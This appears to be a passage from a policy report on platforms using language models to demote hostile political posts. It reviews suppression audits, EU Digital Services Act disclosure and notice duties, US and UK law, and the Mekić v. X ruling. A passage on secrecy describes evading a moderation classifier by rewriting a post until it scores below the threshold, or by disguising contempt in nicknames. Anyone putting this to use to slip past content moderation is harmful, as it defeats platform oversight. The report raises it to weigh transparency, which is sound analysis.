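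Ibrahim and Girmay's study of TikTok shows how easily this kind of comparison can produce a false alarm. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded hourly views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: US immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. When they pooled all 556,946 hourly readings, one side appeared to get less reach, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was below 1 in 10^140.

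The calculation treated each hourly reading as independent evidence. But if one account posts 40 videos and a researcher reads each 99 times, all 3,960 readings are about one account. When Ibrahim and Girmay counted each account once, the gap disappeared for all three subjects. Much of the original gap came from differences in account size and language, since one side of the Israel and Palestine sample had larger accounts and posted mostly in Arabic. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos also drew more reactions per view than videos from the other side. Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that a more engaged audience explains the pattern better than suppression.

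Their test could still miss the kind of demotion a language model would carry out, because they represented each account by its median video. If TikTok had demoted only the most hostile tenth of an account's videos, the median would hardly have changed. They also had too few accounts to detect a slight reduction in reach.

### What claims of suppression rest on

Most claims of suppression start when an author notices a drop in views. In a US survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, 44 percent of people who believed a platform had shadow banned them had noticed a fall in engagement, and 42 percent had looked for their posts from a second account. Neither method reliably detects a demotion.

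American conservatives have made the most prominent claims of political skew. Galeazzi and colleagues note that Musk has cited the "Twitter Files", internal documents he released to journalists, as proof that Twitter's previous managers penalised conservative views. The Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, has opened an inquiry into alleged censorship of conservatives. Unlike view counts, internal documents can prove that staff restricted a particular account, but they show how often staff restricted each side only if they cover all the decisions.

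The complaints continued under Musk. Schneider (2025), in *Can’t Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, claims that X boosts Democratic members of Congress and reduces the reach of Republican ones. The audits of X found instead that For You raised the share of conservative posts, but they measured posts in readers' feeds, not the reach of members of Congress. Efstratiou and colleagues found that officials and other accounts verified under Twitter's old system lost exposure in the ranked feed in 2023, while right-leaning accounts in general gained. Republican politicians could therefore have lost reach while conservative commentators gained it. This would not explain a gap between the two parties in Congress. Testing for such a gap would require comparing members with similar audiences and posting habits.

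Both sides of the Israel and Palestine conflict can find TikTok figures that suit them. In a study that Ibrahim and Girmay review, pro-Palestinian videos had almost five times as many views on average as pro-Israeli ones but a lower median, because a few very popular videos raised the average. Another study compared 318 videos from the fighting of May 2021, but the average follower counts on the two sides differed about tenfold.

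Ibrahim and Girmay also criticise a 2023 report by the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American research group, that compared the number of posts under 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. The group took the uneven totals as a sign of likely deliberate suppression, but it did not adjust for differences in the platforms' ages, users or the countries where they were available. The number of posts under a hashtag also depends on how many people choose to write about the subject, and it does not measure how widely the platform shows their posts.

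Claims like these may be true. Meta did demote political posts for years, as its critics suspected. Anyone testing such a claim should choose the accounts in advance, match them by size, language and posting rate, and count each account once.

### What would isolate a demotion

None of these audits can show that a language model's judgment caused a gap. They measure the whole feed, which combines account suggestions, predicted engagement, rules about links, the owner's popularity and any penalty for content. The experiments that used a browser extension to push hostile posts down did isolate the effect of one rule, but it was the researchers' rule, not the platform's.

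To separate the effect of a content penalty from other influences on views, researchers need a record of each post's language model score, the model and prompt versions, the penalty, the ranking score before and after the penalty, and the number of views. If the penalty starts at a fixed score of 0.7, they could then compare posts that scored 0.69 with posts that scored 0.71. These posts should differ little in other ways, so a sudden drop in views at 0.7 would be the effect of the penalty. This comparison doesn't work for a penalty that increases gradually with the score, because views would not drop suddenly.

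A random exemption can measure the effect of any kind of penalty. The platform could switch the penalty off for a random 2 percent of flagged posts and compare their views with those of the other flagged posts. Audience reactions would not distort the result, because both groups would contain the same kinds of posts and authors.

The same penalty can reduce some posts' reach more than others', because widely shared posts lose a larger fraction of their views. If one party's supporters share more, their flagged posts will lose more reach even if the platform applies the same rule to both parties. Researchers should therefore report both the size of the penalty and the views lost. They also need people to label a sample of the posts, to check the model's decisions.

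Outsiders could begin an audit without these records. Volunteers from several parties could share their view counts and the visibility labels that X's new tool displays, and researchers could compare views of each author's labelled and unlabelled posts. This comparison would miss any penalty that X applies without a label, as it can with replies it treats as spam. The labelled posts might also have had fewer views without a penalty, since a post that a model judges hostile may put readers off.

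Researchers could also publish matched posts from their own accounts, such as two versions of Marta's post that name different parties. This would test the whole system, from the model's score to the final view count. But views vary so much by chance that researchers would need a very large number of posts, and real people would see the insults. The AI-agent team did not let its accounts post, to limit their effect on other users. EU law lets some outside researchers request the platform's own data, which is less intrusive than posting.

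## What platforms must disclose by law

Platforms hold the records that would show whether a post was demoted, and in most countries they can keep those records private. The main exception is the European Union, where the *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to publish some information about how they restrict posts and to give much more to regulators and approved researchers. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

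The Act's duties on automated moderation and recommender systems cover language models, though it has no rules written for them. Suppose a very large platform adopts the rule from the earlier examples. A language model scores each political post for hostility toward the other party's voters, and the platform lowers the ranking of posts that score above 0.5.

### Terms, ranking parameters and a feed without profiling

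Under Article 14, the platform must describe in its terms any restriction it places on users' posts and the tools it uses to moderate them, "including algorithmic decision-making and human review". It must use clear and unambiguous language and tell users about significant changes. So it has to disclose that it demotes hostile political posts, that software makes the decision, and whether people check the results. It does not have to publish its codebook. One sentence about "reducing the distribution of posts that attack people for their political beliefs" might be enough, and Marta could not tell from it whether it covers her post.

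The Act does not define "significant change." Adding an exemption for satire changes the rule, so the platform should tell users about it. Replacing the model could also reduce Marta's reach, but it would not change the wording of the terms, so the platform might not tell users.

Article 14 also requires platforms to apply their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for freedom of expression. Tests for viewpoint bias therefore have some legal weight, because it is hard to call a classifier objective if it wrongly flags one side's posts far more often than the other's.

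Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms do not have to give numbers, so X did more than Article 27 requires when it published its weights. A platform could also argue that a hostility score is not a main parameter because it affects perhaps 2 percent of posts, though for the people who wrote them it may matter more than anything else in the formula. Even if the platform left the penalty out of its ranking explanation, it would still have to describe it as a restriction under Article 14, which, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, also covers demotion.

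A platform that uses a language model to demote posts has a weak case for avoiding both duties by claiming that it has not restricted Marta's post. It could point out that the post breaks no rule and that the Act's definition of content moderation centres on illegal posts and posts that are incompatible with the platform's terms. But the platform has written down which posts it does not want to spread and set up a system to find them, which is effectively a restriction.

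Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act does not require this version to be free of demotion or to show the newest posts first. Because a hostility score describes the post rather than the reader, the platform can apply the same penalty with or without profiling. If the score also draws on the author's past posts, as X's Grox can, a critic could call that profiling of the author, though the Article seems to concern profiles of readers.

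### Error rates in public reports

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish a report on moderation at least once a year, and Article 42 requires very large platforms to publish one every six months. The report must include the number of measures that affected the visibility of posts, sorted by the type of violation, the method of detection and the type of restriction. For automated tools, the platform must state their precise purposes, their safeguards, and "indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error". Very large platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which should show whether a classifier works in German but fails in Slovene.

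The Act does not specify a measure of accuracy, and the choice of measure matters a great deal for a rare category. In the earlier example of a million posts, the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 made 32,400 mistakes, so it was 96.8 percent accurate, although 63 percent of the posts it flagged did not meet the definition. A platform could report an even better figure by counting as errors only the decisions it reversed after a complaint. If it reversed 500 of its 46,400 flagging decisions, its "error rate" would be 1.1 percent.

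Readers of platforms' mandatory reports should look for precision, recall and the false positive rate, measured against human labels on a random sample. Platforms do not have to report errors separately for each political side, so a platform could comply fully while its classifier treated the sides unequally.

### What the transparency database shows about demotion

Article 24 requires platforms to send each moderation decision, with the statement of reasons they owe the author, to a public database run by the Commission. They must do so without undue delay and leave out personal data. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the idea revolutionary, because earlier reports gave only totals over six months or more and outsiders could not study individual decisions. The database opened on 25 September 2023. In its first 100 days it received about 1.49 billion entries, 353 million of them from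 eight social networks, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023).

Platforms can mark an entry as a demotion, but a count of these entries would mean little because platforms decide for themselves what to file. A company that treats a hostility penalty as ordinary ranking files nothing for it.

The number of entries gives some idea of what is missing. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed what the same eight platforms filed from March to October 2024, around the European Parliament elections. They report 1.58 billion entries in total, although their figures for the individual platforms add up to about 1.33 billion. TikTok filed 646 million and X filed 628,000. X's entries cover restrictions of every kind, so it reported at most about 2,600 demotions a day on average. The classifier that Piccardi and colleagues ran on X flagged about a tenth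 of the posts their participants saw. A platform that demoted posts on that scale across the EU, and reported it, would file far more entries than X did.

The entries are also a poor guide to how much moderation is automated. Tessa and colleagues found that X reported 99 percent of its recent decisions as purely manual, with no delay between a post's publication and the decision. They consider this implausible because X mostly reported action against synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard to find by hand at that scale. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their own reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. An outsider who searched the database for political posts demoted by software would have missed any such demotions by those companies.

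Platforms must also choose a reason for each decision from a fixed list. Tessa and colleagues found that platforms on average chose the vague "scope of platform service" for 41 percent of entries in the last 100 days they studied, only slightly less than the 43 percent in the database's first 100 days. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields. Some entries were wrong. On one day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 entries, about 0.1 percent of that day's total, in which it appeared to have moderated posts before they were published.

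The list does include a reason for posts that harm civic discourse or elections. Of the eight largest spikes in moderation that Tessa and colleagues examined, they could link only one to the elections. It came in September 2024, when LinkedIn acted against comments containing election misinformation that users had posted about 45 days earlier. Otherwise the platforms' reported moderation hardly changed, even though several had described special election measures in their risk reports. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the platforms did nothing, since some measures never become entries. A temporary change to the ranking formula would be an example.

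The database's design is also partly to blame. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared its categories with the platforms' own rules and found that the categories overlap with one another and often cover different matters from the rules. The finding about the rules is tentative because the paper's model agreed only modestly with the single human annotator who checked it, but the overlap is visible in the categories. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined the format of an entry, which includes the platform's name, whether it automated the decision, and the restriction's start and end dates. An entry for Marta's post could show that software demoted it on a certain day. But the format has no dedicated field for the model, the prompt version, the score or the threshold, so nobody could use the entry to check the decision.

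### Risk assessments and published audits

Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover effects on civic discourse and elections, and on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Demoting hostile political posts belongs under both headings, because it may make political debate less bitter while depriving people with a real grievance of an audience.

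Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, with particular regard for fundamental rights. It lists testing and adapting the recommender system as one such measure. The platform chooses its measures, and the Act does not oblige it to demote political hostility. In the experiment on X, readers warmed to the other party by only about two points out of 100, and a platform that demotes hostile posts would have to explain in its risk assessment why a gain of that size justifies the loss of reach.

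Under Article 37, each very large platform must pay an outside firm to audit it once a year. The firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous twelve months, and it cannot audit the platform for more than ten years in a row or charge a fee that depends on the result. Its opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under Article 42, the platform must publish the audit report, its risk assessment and its countermeasures within three months of receiving the audit. Because the deadline runs from the audit rather than the assessment, the public may learn of a risk long after the platform identified it. The platform may cut confidential material and anything that would expose security weaknesses, as long as it sends regulators the full version and its reasons for the cuts.

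### Who can see the prompt

The Act does not require a platform to publish its prompt, its model's weights, its threshold or how much it reduces a post's reach. But under Article 40, a very large platform must give regulators the data they need to check compliance and, on request, explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms. The Commission can also order access to the algorithms.

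Researchers can apply for internal data through a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that each EU country appoints. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU. The platform then has 15 days to object that it lacks the data, or that sharing them would create significant security weaknesses or expose trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The European Commission (2026) reported that the coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026.

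| Information about the demotion | Who can obtain it under the Act |
|---|---|
| The rule, and the fact that software applies it | Everyone, in the terms |
| Accuracy and possible error rate | Everyone, in a measure the platform chooses |
| The prompt, the threshold and the size of the penalty | Regulators, and approved researchers if the platform's objections fail |
| Scores and view counts of individual posts | The same |
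| Error rates for each political side | Nobody automatically, though regulators and researchers could calculate them from the scores |
| The model's weights | Regulators, if the Commission orders access |

An approved team could thus get the existing data needed to compare posts just above and just below the threshold. But nothing in Article 40 requires a platform to run an experiment for researchers, such as exempting randomly chosen posts from the penalty.

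### Whether secrecy prevents gaming

Platforms justify keeping prompts secret mainly by arguing that people would exploit them. X gave this reason when it withheld the instructions for Grok. The risk is real with a language model. Someone with the prompt and access to the same model could have another program rewrite a post hundreds of times and publish the first version that scores below the threshold, without risking an account on failed attempts. Spammers would gain the most because they send the same message many times.

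The argument is weaker for political hostility. If Marta read the definition and rewrote her post to criticise the party's policies instead of its voters, she would avoid the penalty by doing what the platform wanted. She would defeat the rule only if she kept the contempt and hid it, such as in a nickname the model does not recognise. Anyone can invent such a nickname without seeing the prompt, because the platform's terms already have to state the general rule.

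Secrecy also does less to prevent evasion than platforms suggest. A campaign with 200 accounts can post variations of an insult and see which ones lose views, or check them for visibility labels with a tool like the one X is testing. An author with one account cannot learn much this way, so a vague rule does the most harm to people who want to follow it.

There is some evidence that publishing ranking weights helps people exploit them. The weights Twitter published in 2023 counted a reply as much as 27 likes, and in November 2026 X had to add labels for posts that fish for replies. But users knew long before 2023 that arguments attract attention, and nobody has measured whether publishing the weights made fishing for replies more common.

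A sensible compromise is for platforms to publish the definition, its exceptions and worked examples, and to share the exact wording and threshold only with regulators, auditors and approved researchers. The Act already permits this limited sharing, but it does not require platforms to publish the definition, exceptions or examples.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, for failings in its public archive of advertisements, and for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern ranking. According to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026), €40 million of it was for obstructing researchers' access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*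 reports the Commission's view that platforms cannot use prices to keep researchers out, refuse them because of where they work, or use contracts to forbid automated collection of public data. This could help outside audits of demotion, which depend on public posts and view counts.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix its advertising archive and researcher access, and gave the company six months to do so. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) also reports that the board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in that case, and that the Commission replied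 that it was ready to defend its position in court.

The European Commission has been investigating how X manages the risks of its recommender system since December 2023. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about the system and to preserve documents about future changes to it. On 26 January 2026 it extended the investigation to X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok, and opened a separate investigation into sexualised images that users had made with the chatbot (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still described the image case as an open test of the Act in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). If regulators cannot enforce the law against child abuse imagery, they are unlikely to do better with contested content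 such as political posts.

The Commission's proceedings against Meta are the most relevant to political demotion. When the Commission opened them in April 2024, it said it suspected that Meta's demotion of political content on Facebook and Instagram broke the Act. It questioned whether Meta had been open enough about the policy, whether users could contest it, and whether Meta had assessed the risks to civic discourse and elections. Meta largely abandoned the policy in January 2025. The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta in July 2026 concerned addictive design, which according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) includes Meta's personalised recommendations.

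On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly examined how its For You feed can lead people into long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission objected both to TikTok's risk assessment, under Article 34, and to its countermeasures, under Article 35 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A platform that introduced a hostility penalty without measuring its errors could face the same two objections.

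Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. This was the fifth preliminary finding against the company, with no far-reaching consequences so far, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

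### The United States

In the United States, no federal statute requires platforms to explain how they rank posts. The First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, also protects a platform's choices about what to show.

In 2021, Texas and Florida tried to limit how platforms moderate political posts. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from "censoring" posts for their viewpoint, which it defined to include reducing a post's visibility. Florida barred large platforms from using ranking or shadow-banning algorithms on posts by or about political candidates. Both laws also required platforms to publish their standards and explain individual decisions. Under the Texas law, a platform could demote posts expressing contempt for one party's voters only if it applied the same rule to posts about the other party's voters, and a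 user might still argue that such contempt is itself a viewpoint.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court rulings on both laws and sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, from news feeds to private messages. Court orders blocking the laws' main limits on moderation stayed in place. In the majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan also gave strong guidance on feeds, writing that a platform that selects and orders posts by its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper does, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve a better balance of opinions.

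The majority did not decide whether the Constitution protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of the platform's own. An engagement model such as X's Phoenix is closer to that description than a hostility score is. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that if a company simply tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to determine what that means, it is unclear whether a person has made an expressive choice. On that reasoning, a platform with a detailed codebook would have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one with a single vague instruction.

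The Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether having to explain each moderation decision would place an undue burden on platforms' speech. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the law would probably force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects, and California gave up those parts in a settlement with X in February 2025. An American court could object to a report like the one Article 15 requires for the same reason.

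Federal officials have treated the issue as one of alleged censorship. An executive order of January 2025 prohibits federal agencies from unconstitutionally restricting Americans' speech, and accuses the previous administration of doing so by pressing platforms to moderate. A month later the Federal Trade Commission asked the public for accounts of platforms that had banned, shadow banned or demonetised users for their opinions. The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a platform that promised political neutrality but secretly demoted one side would run a legal risk even if it had no duty to publish its rules. In August 2025 the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned American technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws might break US law.

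### The United Kingdom

The British Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers illegal material and the protection of children. An earlier draft would have required the largest platforms to address legal but harmful content seen by adults, but the government dropped this requirement in 2022 after critics said it would lead to censorship. The government did not replace it with a general duty to reduce risks to civic discourse.

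The act protects political speech by requiring the largest platforms, which the regulator Ofcom must list, to consider the importance of democratic debate when they decide how to treat a post. They must do so in the same way for a wide range of political opinions. For a platform that demotes hostile political posts, this resembles a duty to test for viewpoint bias, although the act does not prescribe a test. Ofcom can also require the listed platforms to publish yearly reports on subjects it chooses.

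Users have weaker redress in the UK than in the EU. Marta could complain to the platform that automated technology had given her post a lower priority only if she believed the platform had used the technology in a way its terms did not allow. The UK act gives her no general right to a statement of reasons, so she might never know she had grounds to complain. Ofcom does not decide individual disputes, and the act does not provide for independent dispute bodies like those the EU certifies. A 2025 law lets ministers create a scheme to give researchers access to platforms' data, whereas the EU included that access in the Digital Services Act itself.

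### Protection of speech or pressure on it

The case for the EU's duties is that a platform can already suppress political speech, and without disclosure nobody would know. Most of the Act's duties concern what platforms reveal rather than which opinions they demote. A platform may demote hostile posts or leave them alone, as long as it publishes the rule, reports its errors and lets regulators check what it reports. Article 14 requires platforms to respect freedom of expression whichever side a post favours. It also requires them to state their rules in unambiguous language, which is meant to prevent practices like Meta's years of demoting political content under a vague definition.

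Critics object most strongly to Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act does not define a negative effect on civic discourse, but a platform that fails to reduce such effects risks a large fine from the Commission, whose members are politicians. Critics argue that cautious companies will demote too many posts, because demotion is the least conspicuous way to reduce these effects. The Commission's March 2024 guidelines on elections recommended making disinformation less prominent. The guidelines were not binding, but the Commission also decides which platforms to fine.

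Critics gained a strong example in August 2024, when the EU commissioner Thierry Breton published a letter to Musk hours before Musk was due to interview Donald Trump on X. The letter reminded him of X's duties under the Act and warned about the spread of harmful content. The Commission then said that Breton had not cleared it with its president or his colleagues. PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* reports that the US government has accused the EU of censorship and threatened tariffs over its enforcement against technology companies. American officials also press platforms to demote less. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and the Texas law would both make companies wary of a neutral rule that affected one party more.

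Language models make it easier to hide government pressure on platforms. To get a post removed, an official has to identify it, and Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many formal orders they receive from EU governments. But an official could reduce the reach of millions of posts without mentioning any of them by suggesting a new sentence for a model's prompt. An informal suggestion is not an order, so it would not appear in that count. Regulators may also see the prompt when the public cannot, so they could suggest changes that outsiders would struggle to notice.

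The duties to publish rules and error rates are easier to defend than the duty to reduce risks to civic discourse, because publishing an error rate gives a government little power over opinions. The risk duty would be safer if platforms also had to publish every request from a public official to change a demotion rule, along with the log of prompt changes that Palla and colleagues propose. Readers could then see whether a prompt changed after an official's request. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish the requests or the log.

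## Telling authors that a post was demoted

Marta can't learn from published rules and error rates whether the platform demoted her post, because they describe the demotion policy as a whole. If she lives in the EU, the Digital Services Act entitles her to a statement of reasons, but only if the lower rank counts as a restriction.

### When EU law requires a notice

Article 3 of the Act defines content moderation as activities, automated or not, that aim in particular to detect, identify and address illegal posts or posts that violate the platform's terms. The definition includes measures that affect the "availability, visibility, and accessibility" of such posts and gives demotion as an example.

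Article 17, which Prighter's *Statement of reasons* reproduces, requires a platform to give the author "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or incompatible with its terms. Demotion counts as a restriction. This duty applies at the latest from the date the restriction begins, "regardless of why or how it was imposed", so the platform must notify the author even if software made the decision.

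Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts read the Act, says that a restriction of visibility may consist of "demotion in ranking or in recommender systems". It also mentions shadow banning, but Leerssen points out that it uses the term in an older sense, to mean secretly blocking a user from an online community. This makes little legal difference because Article 17 explicitly covers demotion. The original proposal for the Act required statements of reasons only for removals.

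The statement must include:

- what the platform did to the post and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
- the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on someone's report or on its own initiative
- any use of automated means to find the post or make the decision
- the law or the term of service that the platform believes the post breaks, and why
- how the author can contest the decision, through the platform's complaint system, an out-of-court dispute body or the courts.

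The platform's statement has to be specific enough for the author to use those remedies, but it does not have to include the model's name, the score or the prompt. The platform does not have to send a statement if it has no contact details for the author, or if the post is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly advertising spam.

### Demotion or ordinary ranking

Every ranked feed places some posts below others. If Marta's post appears sixth because her followers prefer recipes, the platform owes her no explanation. It is hard to say when a lower ranking becomes a restriction.

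Under Leerssen's test, a platform demotes a post if it lowers the post's score after estimating its engagement. Cuts made by Facebook's "integrity processes", which check posts for problems such as spam after Facebook has scored their relevance, would count as demotions. Article 17 requires the platform to tell the author that it made such a cut, but not how many views the post lost as a result.

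This test does not settle whether the platform acted because the post was illegal or incompatible with its terms, which is also a condition of Article 17. Three cases show why this condition matters.

The easiest case is a post that a language model labels hateful under a published rule and the platform then keeps out of recommendations. The author is entitled to a statement explaining whether software made the decision and how to contest it. A public label naming the rule, like those Twitter introduced in 2023, is not enough because it includes neither.

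A post scored as "political" is a much harder case. A platform that demotes the food bank's appeal will argue that the appeal breaks no rule and that its lower place reflects what users want. This argument has some force, because "incompatible" is an odd word for a post that the platform willingly hosts. But Article 14 requires the platform to set out its restrictions in its terms, and once those terms exclude political posts from recommendations, a political post is incompatible with them in at least that respect. The European Commission's proceedings against Meta include the question of whether the demotion of political content complied with Article 17 (Leerssen, 2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*).

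Meta's method complicates the case further, because leaving predicted comments and shares out of a political post's score changes the relevance scoring itself. Leerssen treats a similar change, Facebook's decision to stop counting "Angry" reactions, as a general ranking change rather than a demotion. But that change applied to every post, while the political formula applied only to posts that a classifier had picked out for their content. The political formula is better counted as a demotion, since otherwise a platform could avoid Article 17 by rewriting any penalty as a special formula. A platform owes the author no notice when a reader has chosen to snooze politics, because the platform has imposed nothing on the author.

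The last case is a hostility score that lowers a post's ranking score by 10 percent. The cut is separate from the engagement score and enforces a written rule, so Leerssen's test suggests that the platform should notify the author. Leerssen advises against exempting small cuts, using a 1 percent reduction as the example, because the effect of a cut is so hard to calculate. The same reasoning applies if a platform argues that a 10 percent cut is too small to matter.

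The resharing formula from earlier supports this advice. Suppose a 10 percent cut lowers the chance of each view by 10 percent. A post that gains 0.9 more views from each view would fall from 1,000 views to about 474, a loss of more than half. A post that gains only 0.2 more views from each view would lose 12 percent. Even a 1 percent cut would reduce the first post's views by 9 percent.

The ramp described earlier makes it practical to require notice of every demotion, however small. Under the simple multiplier, almost every post is demoted slightly, so the platform would have to notify almost every author. Under the ramp, posts scoring up to 0.5 are not demoted and need no notice, and the demotion reaches 10 percent at a score of about 0.58.

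Leerssen acknowledges that his test may push platforms to move their most controversial measures to places that the law does not recognise as moderation, much as rules on public meetings can push lawmakers into private conversations. For example, a platform could feed the hostility score into its engagement model as one signal among thousands. The post would still lose reach, but there would be no separate demotion to report. Leerssen concludes that regulators have to examine the ranking process themselves instead of relying on the company's description.

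### Mekić v. X

The first known court ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 came from Amsterdam in July 2024 and concerned a post about a political proposal. Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist, had more than 20,000 followers on X and paid $9.68 a month for a Premium account. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news story about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's automated system flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X restricted his whole account.

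X did not tell him about the restriction. On 13 October other users noticed that they could not find him. X had stopped suggesting his account when people typed his name, listing his posts in search results, and showing them to people who did not follow him. He wrote to X that day and again on 15 October, and received a standard reply that a specialist might get back to him "in select cases". He applied to the court on 24 October. X did not explain the restriction until 12 January 2024, when its lawyers wrote that the post had triggered it, that a review had found no violation, and that X had lifted it.

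Mekić represented himself under the European Small Claims Procedure, which covers claims of up to €5,000. X argued that the case was too complex for that procedure. It also said that its main functions had remained available to him, that its terms let it withdraw features, and that Article 17 did not apply because X had restricted an account, not a specific post. It argued that sending such notices would be disproportionate given the number of posts on X.

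The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected these defences. It held that a term allowing X to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason was unfair to consumers, so X could not rely on it and had broken its contract. On Article 17, the judge reasoned that reducing the visibility of a whole account also reduces the visibility of each post. None of X's messages met the legal requirements. The standard reply did not mention that X had taken a measure, and the January letter did not explain how to contest it. X said it had also sent an explanation in November, but it could not prove that the message had arrived, and the judge found the wording too general. As for scale, the judge noted that the Act places more obligations on large platforms.

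The consequences for X were small. The judge concluded that X had breached Article 17 but declined to formally declare this, because Mekić now knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from the breach. The judge also refused to order a fuller statement, since Mekić was already in court and did not need to be told that he could go there. X had to pay $1.87, about six days' subscription, and €162.43 in costs. It also had to give Mekić an effective point of contact within two weeks or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000. A platform could conclude from this that it loses little by not telling authors about demotions until someone sues.

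Larger damages might change that calculation. In June 2024 the appeal court in Ghent, Belgium, ruled against Meta in a case about hidden restrictions (Hof van beroep Gent, 2024). Leerssen reports that Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, received €27,279.03. The events predated the Digital Services Act, and the court applied the rules on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

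X complained at the Amsterdam hearing that the small claims procedure allowed no appeal, and the ruling stands. A parallel case, in which Mekić used the GDPR to demand his data, did go to appeal. On 4 July 2024 the court ordered X to comply or pay €4,000 a day, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the order covered the automated decision, X's "reputation scores" and labels, and Mekić's entries in Guano, X's internal log of its actions on an account.

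X handed over the log with large parts blacked out, claiming trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full version and rejected most of the redactions in April 2026, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). Van Bruggen (2026) told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet* that the Dutch government regards the judgment as an application of existing law. Mekić had needed two and a half years to win access to the records of a restriction that, by his own calculation of damages, lasted less than a week.

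His case was also unusually easy to prove, because anyone could search for his name and fail to find it. Leerssen notes that an author whose posts only move down a feed might struggle to prove it in court. Marta therefore depends on the platform to notify her, or on a regulator to check that it does.

### A day's warning for news organisations

Media outlets have a stronger right to notice than Marta, who may be told as the penalty begins. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act has applied since August 2025 and is described in a European Commission answer to the European Parliament (Virkkunen, 2026). Before a very large platform restricts the visibility of an outlet's post under the platform's own terms, it must send the outlet a statement of reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply.

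A language model can judge a newspaper's column hostile within seconds of its posting. But if the platform waits a day for the newspaper's reply before demoting it, most people who would have seen the column in their feeds probably have seen it by then. The rule therefore comes close to exempting the outlets it covers from demotion of individual posts, while a reader who copies the column's harshest sentence into her own post could lose reach at once.

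The difference may be justified, because a wrongly demoted news report loses its value within hours and a later correction cannot restore it. But the 24 hours may protect outlets less than they appear to. Virkkunen added that the rule does not change platforms' duty to reduce systemic risks, so a platform could present its hostility penalty as a measure to protect civic discourse and argue that it need not wait. It could also call the penalty ordinary ranking, as in the dispute over political posts, and not notify the outlet at all.

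### What platforms show authors

The most detailed recent example is the Under the Hood report, which X began testing in August 2026. According to Social Media Today, X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach. A Japanese web developer downloaded a report and published it on Roboin Blog in *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026).

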